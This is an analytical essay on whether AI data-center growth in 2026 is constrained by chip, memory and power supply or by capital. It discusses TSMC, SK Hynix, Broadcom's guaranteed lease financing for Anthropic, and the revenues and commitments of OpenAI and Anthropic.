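That argument has some gaps. Part of the extra spending went to higher memory prices, and data centers start drawing power some time after their owners pay for them. Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. Most importantly, the IEA built the bottlenecks into its forecast, so the forecast reflects the agency's judgment of how serious they are and isn't a separate measurement of them. The agency also included money among the constraints, describing a scramble for "electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital".

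### Whether chips are waiting for electricity

If power were the tightest limit everywhere, finished chips would be piling up in warehouses or sitting in unpowered buildings. TSMC has looked for signs of this, because a customer with a large stock of unused chips will soon stop ordering. Wei told analysts in July that the company checks the progress, location and racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory. By October it had also sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

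This is evidence against a large stock of idle chips, at least among the big cloud companies. But it isn't independent, because customers who want a bigger share of TSMC's wafers have an incentive to look ready, and TSMC had an incentive to reassure investors.

A power shortage can also slow construction without leaving any chips idle. A builder that knows its grid connection will be two years late can order its chips two years later. The shortage then shows up as late capacity or orders that are never placed. Microsoft's October capex cut followed late deliveries of capacity, which fits this pattern, but the cause could have been power, labor or missing parts.

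Some developers in the United States are avoiding slow grid connections by generating their own electricity from natural gas. Eco-Business reported that orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose by 70 percent in 2025, and that the IEA thinks onsite gas plants could supply data centers with 15 to 27 gigawatts. These developers are getting around the shortage of grid capacity by spending more money. A company with plenty of cash can accept the extra cost to open early, but one that depends on loans has to borrow more, and its lenders may decide whether the site opens.

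### Prices, waiting times and advance commitments

Rising prices for chips and memory, long waits for delivery, and buyers committing money well in advance would all suggest that supply is the limit. Prices are the most informative sign, because demand raises them only when buyers can pay. If buyers were running out of money while suppliers had chips to spare, the suppliers would have to offer discounts.

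Memory passed this test in the autumn of 2026. SK Hynix's revenue rose 32 percent in a single quarter, to 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion), and its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, a margin of about 80 percent. A memory maker can hardly increase its output by a third in three months, so higher prices and a shift to more expensive products probably account for most of the rise. Makers of phones, computers and game consoles were struggling to avoid passing the cost of memory on to their customers.

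Wafer prices are a less clear sign of scarcity. Li (2026), in *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan*, reported tightening capacity at Taiwan's foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and chip prices rising into the second half of the year. TSMC, however, has chosen to charge less than it could. Wei told shareholders in June that the company would not be able to meet demand for a long time but that he would keep prices stable, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*. He told analysts in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase. A seller that holds its prices down has to allocate its goods some other way, so TSMC's stable prices are not evidence that wafers are plentiful.

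Rising waiting times are better evidence of a shortage than long ones, because chip factories and transmission lines take years to build even in a weak market. Waits were long in late 2026, and the IEA's finding that supply chains tightened suggests they were also getting longer, at least for power equipment.

TSMC's own statements about the gap are less consistent. In June, Wei called supply "a little bit tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By July he called the gap "so big". In October, according to the Yicai report on the results, he said the gap was still large but he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. That is more cautious than the forecast of a tighter 2027 in 박's account of the same call.

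The evidence on advance commitments is also incomplete. SK Hynix's long-term agreements, which Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) also reported, show that buyers were willing to promise purchases two years ahead. A promise to buy is weaker evidence than a deposit, which shows that the customer has money and fears missing out on supply. A customer with only a contract may later try to renegotiate. The agreements therefore support the view that physical supply is the tightest limit, but how strongly depends largely on their terms, particularly whether customers can reduce their purchases if their funding falls through.

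Investors seem to doubt that the shortage will last. At the end of October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak, even after jumping 10.9 percent on the day of its results. Ganglani attributed the decline to fears that bottlenecks in building data centers and worries about returns would slow AI spending. Today's memory prices reflect what buyers can pay for now, while the shares reflect guesses about 2028 and beyond, so memory can be expensive and the shares low without either being mispriced.

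### Orders that nobody has funded

People who think capital is the limit can reply that orders and announced projects overstate the demand that buyers can pay for. Some exaggeration is almost certain. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 processors and expects its supplier to deliver only half of any order. It orders 200 and receives 100. The supplier can truthfully report that it met only half of its orders, even though the customer has all the processors it needs. Intel's figure might include some of this padding, but we can't tell how much from the published number.

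Grid queues are even less reliable, because a developer can apply for power in several places and build only where it gets an answer first. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and storage as well as data centers, so it is a poor measure of demand from AI. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term, which suggests that outdated rules cause much of the delay.

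Wei made the point about orders himself in July. He told analysts he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because each chief executive plans to win and they cannot all win.

TSMC's discounted estimate is the best answer to this objection, since the company tries to remove the orders that customers could not finance or power. TSMC would also lose a lot of money on empty factories if the estimate were too high, having raised its 2026 capital budget in July from $52–56 billion to the current $60–64 billion. This makes its October estimate much stronger evidence than a list of announced projects. Its later reassurances add little. DIGITIMES reported on 23 November that Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, was still stressing the strength of Taiwan's chip industry, under a headline about advanced capacity still falling short of demand.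 But he was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to protect confidence in the economy.

Hock Tan's warning could be right even if TSMC's estimate is too. The companies that buy from TSMC's customers are mainly big cloud companies, so weaker borrowers could run short of money while TSMC still sells every wafer it makes. The estimate also depends on how long today's funding will last, and TSMC has no special knowledge of bond markets. Wei expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip along the way.

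The evidence suggests that physical supply is the limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, and probably for much of 2027. Memory prices are the strongest evidence, followed by TSMC's estimate. It is much less clear which physical input is tightest. Suppliers or agencies describe packaging, memory and power each as a bottleneck, and the tightest input may differ from site to site.

The new factories will provide a better test. If TSMC sells all of its added 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer output in 2027 and 2028 while memory stays expensive, buyers will have shown that they had the money but lacked the chips. If memory prices fall and deliveries speed up while announced data centers remain unbuilt, then chips and memory were no longer the limit. The cause could then be a shortage of power, builders' failure to raise the money, or their decision that they no longer wanted the computing. Telling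 these apart would require evidence on the loans builders sought and the terms lenders offered.

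## The view that lenders and chipmakers will supply the money

Some people in finance and the chip industry expect lenders to keep finding ways to fund AI builders that run short of cash. Banks, insurers and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) have large sums to lend, and AI builders pay them more interest than governments do. Chipmakers also have a reason to help, and they can guarantee loans so that their customers borrow more cheaply than they could alone. If both groups keep doing this, a shortage of money will make construction more expensive but should not delay it for long.

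Hock Tan supported this view two weeks after the Singapore panel. On 26 October, three banks and the asset manager Blackstone announced a $63 billion financing to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. "This validates that there is capital available to finance such growth," he said in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Both this statement and his seemingly opposite warning could be true if lenders will fund frontier labs mainly when a company like Broadcom shares the risk.

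### Where the money comes from

Blackstone and Apollo, another American asset manager, funded Broadcom's first large deal in June. In the announcement, Apollo (2026) put its assets under management at about $1.03 trillion and Blackstone's at more than $1.3 trillion. Most of this money is already in property, companies and other loans, so the totals are a poor guide to how much either firm could spend on chips.

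The insurers behind these firms are a better reason to expect more lending. A company that sells annuities takes in money now and pays it out over decades, so it wants safe debt that pays steadily. Apollo's insurance business, Athene, bought some of the June debt. *Wall Street’s New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Blackstone's credit business manages $550 billion, including $290 billion for insurers. Duprey meant this as a warning that losses on AI hardware could reach people who hold annuities.

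Banks, by contrast, promise the money, collect fees and then try to sell much of the debt to investors. A bank's promise is therefore good evidence that a project will get its money, but weaker evidence that anyone wants to hold the debt for five years.

### How the leasing works

Broadcom's deals rely on a special-purpose vehicle, or SPV, a separate company that borrows money, owns assets such as chips and leases them out. A typical deal has five steps:

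1. An investor puts a small sum into the SPV as its owner, and lenders supply the rest.
2. The SPV buys racks of accelerators and network equipment from Broadcom.
3. The lab leases the racks, usually for five years.
4. The lab's rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loans.
5. If the lab stops paying, the SPV can sell the racks, and Broadcom covers part of any shortfall.

The loans come in layers. Senior lenders are repaid first, so junior lenders absorb losses before them and charge more for the risk. Bankers also call these layers first-lien and second-lien debt. A lien is a legal claim on the equipment.

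Broadcom's promise in the last step is a residual value guarantee. Under such a guarantee, the guarantor usually pays if the equipment is worth less than an agreed sum at a later date. According to *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026), a Wallstreetcn article that drew on Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, Broadcom pays only if the lab has also defaulted. As long as the lab kept paying its rent, Broadcom would owe nothing even if the chips lost nearly all their value.

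The lab doesn't have to pay upfront for its computing, and Broadcom makes a sale without lending any cash. On the September earnings call, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the company was helping the two leading labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow and the significant upfront investments", the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported.

### The $35 billion deal in June

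On 9 June 2026, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced a joint platform to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. That is about as much as Broadcom plans to deliver to those two labs. According to 龙, in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资*, Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, and OpenAI with 5 in 2028.

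However, the platform is a framework for future deals, and in June only the first $35 billion had lenders. This money was to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing at sites linked to the data-center company Fluidstack. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators that Google develops with Broadcom.

Different lenders wanted different layers of the financing, according to Bloomberg's account, which 董's June article passed on. Banks bought $6 billion of the safest debt, at one percentage point above US government bonds. Athene and other institutions bought $24 billion at 5.75 percent. Broadcom backed both of these senior layers. It did not back the $4.5 billion of junior debt, which paid 8.5 percent. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, put in $0.8 billion and became the owner of the SPV.

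If the $24 billion had also cost 8.5 percent instead of 5.75 percent, the SPV would have paid another $660 million in interest each year. That is a rough estimate of what Broadcom's support saved, and it is probably too high, because senior lenders would have accepted a lower rate than junior lenders even without the guarantee.

In its report for the quarter ended 3 May, Broadcom described its promise as a backstop for the customer's lease payments, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The exposure grows as racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays rent. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have paid some rent before the last racks arrive.

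### Who pays if the lab defaults

The layers of the June deal determine who would bear a loss. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying with all the racks in place and none of the loans repaid, and the SPV sold the racks for, say, $20 billion. Senior lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would take all of it, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion. Junior lenders would lose their $4.5 billion, and Atlas would lose its $0.8 billion.

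The table adds a higher and a lower sale price. It leaves out unpaid interest and the costs of the sale.

| Racks sell for ($ billion) | SPV's owner loses | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 20 | 0 |

The SPV's owner loses money first, then the junior lenders, then Broadcom. Senior lenders lose money only if Broadcom fails to pay or the shortfall exceeds Broadcom's maximum payment. Anthropic would still owe the rent, so any rent the SPV recovered would reduce these losses.

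Broadcom also has alternatives to paying for a bad sale. It told investors that it could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. With the lease, it would have to pay the rent but could offer the computing to someone else. That might cost it less than selling thousands of racks at once.

A $10 billion payment would hurt Broadcom less than it seems to, because the company would already have sold the racks. If it received most of the $35 billion, it would be giving back less than a third of the price. In the quarter to 3 May, its chip business spent $4.6 billion producing goods it sold for $15 billion. Profit margins on complete racks are probably thinner, because they include parts Broadcom has to buy. It might still make a profit after a moderate payment, but would be very unlikely to after paying $20 billion.

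The danger for Broadcom is that if Anthropic defaulted, its racks would probably also sell for a low price. If Anthropic could not pay because demand for AI had collapsed, few other companies would want the racks, though Google, which already uses TPUs, might still buy them.

### The $63 billion deal in October

Early reports differed on the size of the next financing. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) described talks in August to raise more than $60 billion for Anthropic and others. *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026) put the figure at up to $100 billion. The companies later announced $63 billion for Anthropic alone, with deliveries starting in 2027.

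They did not publish a breakdown of the $63 billion financing. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the deal, put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion (republished by KSL as *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*). 董 gave about $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, half of it from Blackstone. Those figures fall roughly $3 billion short of the total, and the difference may be the owner's stake or a result of rounding.

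According to the announcement, Blackstone is "the sole provider of the committed portion" of the junior debt, which suggests that another portion was not yet committed. If Blackstone's share is $9 billion, the SPV may still have needed about $9 billion from other junior lenders when the deal was announced.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom's guarantee this time covers the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding lease payments and the racks' sale price, according to Bloomberg's account in 董's article. With $20 billion outstanding, the guaranteed sum would be $14.5 billion. If the racks sold for $8 billion, Broadcom would pay $6.5 billion. The percentage was probably meant to match the senior debt, since 72.5 percent of $60 billion is exactly the $43.5 billion in the Reuters report.

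The deal nearly failed. 董, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that some of the banks had considered pulling out in the preceding weeks because interest rates had risen, AI seemed riskier, and they thought the pay was too low for the risk. Hock Tan negotiated with bank executives over the last weekend and agreed to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses.

The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds to investors, as early as the first quarter of 2027, to reduce their share of the loan. They have promised to cap the interest rate, so they could lose money if market rates rise before the sale. The sale will test demand for this debt better than the October announcement did, because bond investors can wait or demand a lower price.

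Accounts already differ on demand for the June debt. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apollo had not finished selling its share to other investors, while an Apollo spokesperson said the firm had sold everything it meant to. Either way, Anthropic had the money, so a slow sale would mainly limit how much Apollo could lend next time.

### Anthropic's leases and the loan to pay the rent

Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on the day of the October announcement. In its S-1 prospectus, it disclosed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom that carry about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest. Duprey, who quoted the filing, noted that neither side can cancel a lease during its term except after a default. Spread evenly, the rent would come to about $32 billion a year.

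At the start of October, Reuters had reported a smaller figure, a five-year commitment of $125.2 billion, in *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, published by KSL. The larger total is $36 billion higher, which is close to the size of the June deal, so it may include the June leases.

Broadcom has also agreed that it, or a financing partner it chooses, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent, through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. This is separate from the banks' senior loan to the SPV for buying the racks, which many reports also put at $42 billion.

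Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and let the interest build up for five years, it would owe about $64.6 billion. Such a loan helps a company that expects to be much richer later, but it doesn't lower the cost of the chips.

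Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion, according to 董. Together with Broadcom's $42 billion and the October deal's $63 billion, that makes $125 billion, almost exactly the value of the lease that Reuters reported. The match could be a coincidence, but if it is not, the companies have found money for nearly the whole lease, and Broadcom would be lending or guaranteeing about two thirds of it.

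Critics call such arrangements circular financing. Broadcom could lend Anthropic money for rent, which Anthropic would pay to the SPV. The SPV could then use the rent to repay the banks' loan, which Broadcom guaranteed and which paid for Broadcom's racks. The financing is not fully circular, because the banks, Blackstone and Athene supply money from outside. But the more of the rent Broadcom lends, the less its chip sales show about what Anthropic could afford without help.

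The loan might also be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it. Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of its rent due immediately and restrict its use of the $42 billion. It has already put cash into an account reserved for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

Anthropic could have bought the $63 billion of equipment outright. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. But Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about five times the Broadcom rent, so buying the equipment would have left less money for the other commitments. Anthropic has taken on these commitments even though its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

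### OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD

Broadcom wants to arrange something similar for OpenAI, but those plans are much less certain. On 8 October, Bloomberg reported early talks about roughly $30 billion of debt to buy the chips the two companies are developing. 龙, who relayed the report, noted that no formal process had begun. The figure of more than $50 billion in 龙's later article on the Singapore panel may include money other than debt, or the plan may have grown.

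OpenAI expects to start using the first of these chips, called Jalapeño, late in 2026 and to install many more in 2027. Unlike TPUs, they have no large second user, so lenders will probably rely more on Broadcom's promise or on OpenAI's ability to pay.

Nvidia has partnered with six finance firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers' AI infrastructure, according to *The AI race may be decided by financing* (Brady, 2026). That is about five times the combined size of Broadcom's June and October deals. But the figure is a target, and other firms would supply the money, while Broadcom's deals already have named lenders. Nvidia also owns stakes in AI companies worth almost $100 billion.

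AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, has offered OpenAI and Meta warrants, which would let them buy up to 320 million AMD shares at a penny each. At a hypothetical price of $200 a share, those shares would be worth about $64 billion. The customers could sell them and spend the money on chips. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company.

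A guarantee or a warrant works much like a discount, except that the chipmaker keeps its list price. Brady asked whether customers tied to a supplier in this way still pay the right price and can shop around. Anthropic similarly warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest.

Supplier finance is also an old practice. Brady cited General Motors and General Electric, which helped customers pay for their products for decades. General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital, came to make almost half of the company's earnings, but the financial crisis exposed weaknesses that investors had not seen.

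### What the guarantees show about lenders

Part of the case that money is plentiful is that lenders provided more financing without a Broadcom guarantee. About $5.3 billion of the financing had no guarantee in June, compared with about $19.5 billion in October, based on Reuters' estimate of the senior debt. The guaranteed share fell from 85 percent to 69 percent. If lenders would not accept any of Anthropic's risk, the part without a guarantee should have shrunk or disappeared.

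About $9 billion of the October junior debt may not have had a lender yet, which weakens this evidence. The junior layers are also still small compared with the whole, so $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent does not show that Anthropic could have borrowed all $35 billion at that rate. Each additional billion would have needed another lender willing to take the same risk.

Competition may also explain the guarantees. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". If so, Broadcom offers its support to win orders, even from labs that could find money elsewhere. Anthropic's $131 billion is fairly consistent with this explanation.

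This view does not explain the last weekend of negotiations in October. The banks already had Broadcom's support for the senior debt and still wanted a higher rate and better protection. If lenders had been competing to get into the deal, Hock Tan probably would not have needed to improve the terms at the last minute. The banks would not fund this deal on the terms first offered, though they were not refusing to fund AI in general.

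I think the guarantees separate a project's need for cash from its need for someone to bear the risk that the lab fails. Lenders seem to have plenty of cash for debt that is almost as safe as Broadcom's own. Investors willing to take the lab's risk are scarcer and charge more, so Broadcom's shareholders are taking much of that risk instead.

Broadcom's own finances therefore limit the whole arrangement. At the start of May, it held $19.6 billion in cash and owed $66.7 billion. Its guarantees on the June and October deals could reach $71 billion to $73 billion, more than its own debt, if both hit their maximum at the same time. That is unlikely, because Anthropic will be paying down the June leases while the October racks are still arriving, and used racks will have some resale value.

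According to Duprey, Thuener told investors on the September call that Broadcom might provide "modest residual value guarantees", which the company considered low risk. SiliconANGLE attributed the remark about guarantees to Hock Tan. An analyst brought up the $29 billion maximum on the June deal, which is larger than Broadcom's cash and therefore more than "modest". Management confirmed the figure but declined to give a maximum for all future deals.

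Future guarantees would have to be much larger. Broadcom expects AI revenue of $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. If two thirds of this $345 billion comes from labs that need SPV financing, and Broadcom guarantees 69 percent of that, as in October, the guarantees would total almost $160 billion before any repayments, well over twice its May debt. Broadcom might manage this, since it generated $10.5 billion of cash from operations in a single quarter, but lenders would probably want to know how it could pay if its largest customer failed.

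Anthropic is set to become that customer in 2027. A default would therefore cut Broadcom's revenue just as lenders asked it to honor its guarantees. Moody's, the credit rating agency, called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short period. Broadcom announced two in under five months and was discussing a third.

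Broadcom gave investors a similar warning in its quarterly report. It said that backstops could increase its exposure to customer defaults, that it might then need to borrow or sell shares, and that it could not be sure of doing so on acceptable terms. The company supplying the guarantees could therefore face a shortage of capital too. Companies routinely include such warnings in their filings, so this one is not a sign of trouble at Broadcom.

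### How Broadcom's interests bear on the warning

Broadcom needs its customers to find money because it has to pay for the goods it has committed to buy, whether or not the labs can pay for the finished racks. By 3 May it had $128 billion of binding purchase commitments, mostly for inventory, with $55 billion falling in its 2027 financial year and $73 billion in 2028. Its five largest end customers already accounted for about 45 percent of its revenue.

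Hock Tan therefore had reasons to stress a shortage of capital. Doing so would help him explain to shareholders why a chip company was guaranteeing tens of billions of dollars of other companies' debt. If sales fell short, he could blame financing rather than weak demand for Broadcom's chips. A shortage also makes Broadcom's support more valuable, since a lab that cannot borrow cheaply alone has a reason to choose a supplier that will back its loans. He came close to making that pitch on 26 October, when he said Broadcom was "uniquely positioned" to enable the growth.

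But the warning could also have hurt Tan. On 12 October Broadcom was still negotiating with the banks on the Anthropic deal and had begun talks about OpenAI. Calling capital the biggest constraint gave the banks a reason to ask for more, and they did get more two weeks later. Chip executives usually prefer to reassure investors about funding, and Broadcom's shares fell the day he gave the warning. Because the warning went against his immediate interest, it deserves somewhat more trust than one that served it.

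He was also unusually well placed to know, because he had spent the previous five months asking banks, insurers and credit funds for money on a scale that few chip executives had. He may already have sensed that some of the banks were unhappy. But he knew mainly about lending to Anthropic and OpenAI, so his experience supports a claim about frontier labs better than one about Amazon or Microsoft, which can borrow on their own credit.

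His October reassurance deserves more skepticism because he gave it in an announcement promoting the deal, after the banks had agreed, when every company involved wanted the financing to look successful. The money became available only after Broadcom had promised to cover losses on the senior debt and he had personally persuaded the banks to stay.

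## The view that the real limit is what AI earns

The banks that considered leaving Broadcom's October deal had money to lend, but AI had come to seem riskier to them. This fits another explanation of the capital shortage, which is that investors fund whatever they expect to repay them but doubt that AI will earn enough.

If the invented $10 billion data center lasts five years and is then worthless, it has to bring in about $2.5 billion a year after running costs to give investors the 8.4 percent annual return they wanted. Investors who expect $3 billion a year will value it at $11.9 billion and fund it. If they come to expect only $2.3 billion, they will value it at $9.1 billion and refuse to fund it, even though interest rates have not changed and they have as much money as before. The builder would still experience this as a shortage of capital.

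On December 4, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia fell 8 percent, though its chief executive's Senate hearing the day before was probably part of the reason. Investors had become less willing to put money into AI, even though the world's savings had not shrunk that day.

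Investors can also fund losses for years if they believe profits will follow. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and it still had more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September 2026. The view is hard to refute because its supporters can attribute any investor's refusal to low expectations of profit. They need separate evidence of what the labs earn and what customers get for their money.

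### What the two executives said about returns

Lip-Bu Tan linked the return on investment to how companies use AI. According to 龙, he said that growth beyond the next two to three years would depend on whether companies put AI to real use, become more efficient and gain measurable economic benefits.

Hock Tan was harsher about the companies that buy AI. Labs charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Osmonbekov reported that Tan accused companies of "wasting money" on tokens for experiments. Tan compared them to a child whose parents hand over $10 of tokens at a video arcade: "you finish it in 10 minutes and you haven't learned anything." According to Deutscher, Tan thought that pilot projects supplied a sizable portion of the labs' business revenue, and that the labs needed more customers who could earn back what they spend.

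Revenue from pilots can disappear when the trial budget runs out, so a lender considering a five-year lease should trust it less than revenue from routine work. But the arcade comparison is a little unfair, because a company that runs ten trials and keeps the one that works has learned something, and the money it spent on the other nine is part of the cost of finding it.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

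The $50 billion that Hock Tan discussed on the panel was OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September. OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of a year's usage to calculate this figure, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Its actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second quarter, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Four such quarters would make $40 billion, so the annualized figure implies that September sales were about 25 percent above the quarter's average.

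An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Companies also publish adjusted results that leave out certain costs, often including shares given to employees. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its adjusted operating margin, the result as a percentage of revenue, improved from −150 percent to −109 percent, although the loss grew by $0.8 billion.

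Hock Tan blamed the losses on training, so he said the $50 billion "doesn't tell anything at this point" except that frontier models could bring in a lot more revenue. According to Osmonbekov, OpenAI expected to spend more than $25 billion on training in 2026, or a little over $6 billion a quarter. At that rate, training seems to explain over half of the third-quarter loss, and OpenAI would still have lost more than $4 billion without it. Training could explain more if OpenAI has spent well beyond its forecast. It may have, since it now expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned.

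Revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November, annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal forecast, which must have been around $62 billion. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, cited the Wall Street Journal's explanation that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, customers hold back when a new model disappoints them, so OpenAI cannot simply cut training to become profitable.

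OpenAI said it was still very early in realizing the technology's economic potential. It told Fortune that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing rapidly. Advertising had reached an annualized $3 billion, too little to make up for a disappointing model.

### Anthropic's revenue and margins

Anthropic's accounts are more detailed because it had to publish them before listing its shares. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026) took these figures from the amended S-1 prospectus in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

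Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on multiyear ones, and a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent, compared with 19 percent in the second quarter.

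Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term computing because it lacked enough cheaper long-term capacity, so the shortage of computing reduced its profit more than weak demand did. This complicates the argument that AI earns too little. If the same computing had cost half as much, Anthropic's adjusted margin would have been about 30 percent.

Profit on serving customers seems to be much higher. Anthropic's gross margin exceeds 80 percent, according to a Financial Times report that Deutscher cited, but the figure excludes training costs and the share of revenue that goes to sales partners. A lab has to pay for both, so the figure mostly shows that answering customers' requests brings in more money than it costs.

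| Billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Revenue, third quarter | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | −10.9 | about 2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |
| Latest annualized revenue | about 50 (November) | about 81 (October) |

Anthropic's latest annualized figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

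### Why the two labs' revenues are hard to compare

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, Reuters reported that the figure was actually almost $50 billion, in a dispatch that KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had given investors the higher figure to make comparison with Anthropic easier.

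Both labs sell some of their AI through cloud companies. In Mills's example, a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

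The choice changes revenue and margins but not profit. Suppose the cloud company keeps $30 and the lab's other costs are $50. The lab earns $20 under either method, a margin of 20 percent on revenue of $100 or nearly 29 percent on revenue of $70.

Brady estimated that Anthropic's revenue would probably be about a third lower without its cloud partners' sales. On that estimate, its third-quarter revenue would fall to $11.3 billion, only 13 percent more than OpenAI's, and its adjusted margin would rise to about 22 percent. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's revenue by 40 percent, as the annualized figures suggest, OpenAI's margin would be about −78 percent. Accounting differences may therefore explain most of Anthropic's lead in revenue, but they do not explain OpenAI's losses.

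### How much Anthropic would have to earn

By November, Anthropic's commitments had grown to about $895.4 billion, including its Broadcom leases, and nearly all of it was for computing and infrastructure. According to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, about $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion before 2031. The difference, about $378 billion, falls due over the three and a quarter years from October 2027, an average of $116 billion a year.

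In the third quarter Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. Other costs were about 27 percent of revenue, which left the 15 percent adjusted margin. With other costs at that share, Anthropic could spend up to 73 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and still break even. The table applies these ratios to the commitments.

| Billions of dollars a year | Committed spending | Revenue needed for a 15% margin | Revenue needed to break even |
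|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70 | 120 | 95 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 116 | 200 | 159 |

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so it needs about two and a half times that to keep its margin in the later period. Steady growth of about 40 percent a year would produce an average of $200 billion. Revenue grew faster than that in the third quarter alone.

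The first year is harder because sales would have to grow by about 24 percent every quarter to total $120 billion by September 2027. Sacra's estimates of Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 23 percent, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, which is almost exactly the pace it needs. If sales grew by 40 percent a year, Anthropic would take in about $94 billion in the first year and roughly break even on an adjusted basis. It could cover a modest loss from its cash. But Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, pointed to a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

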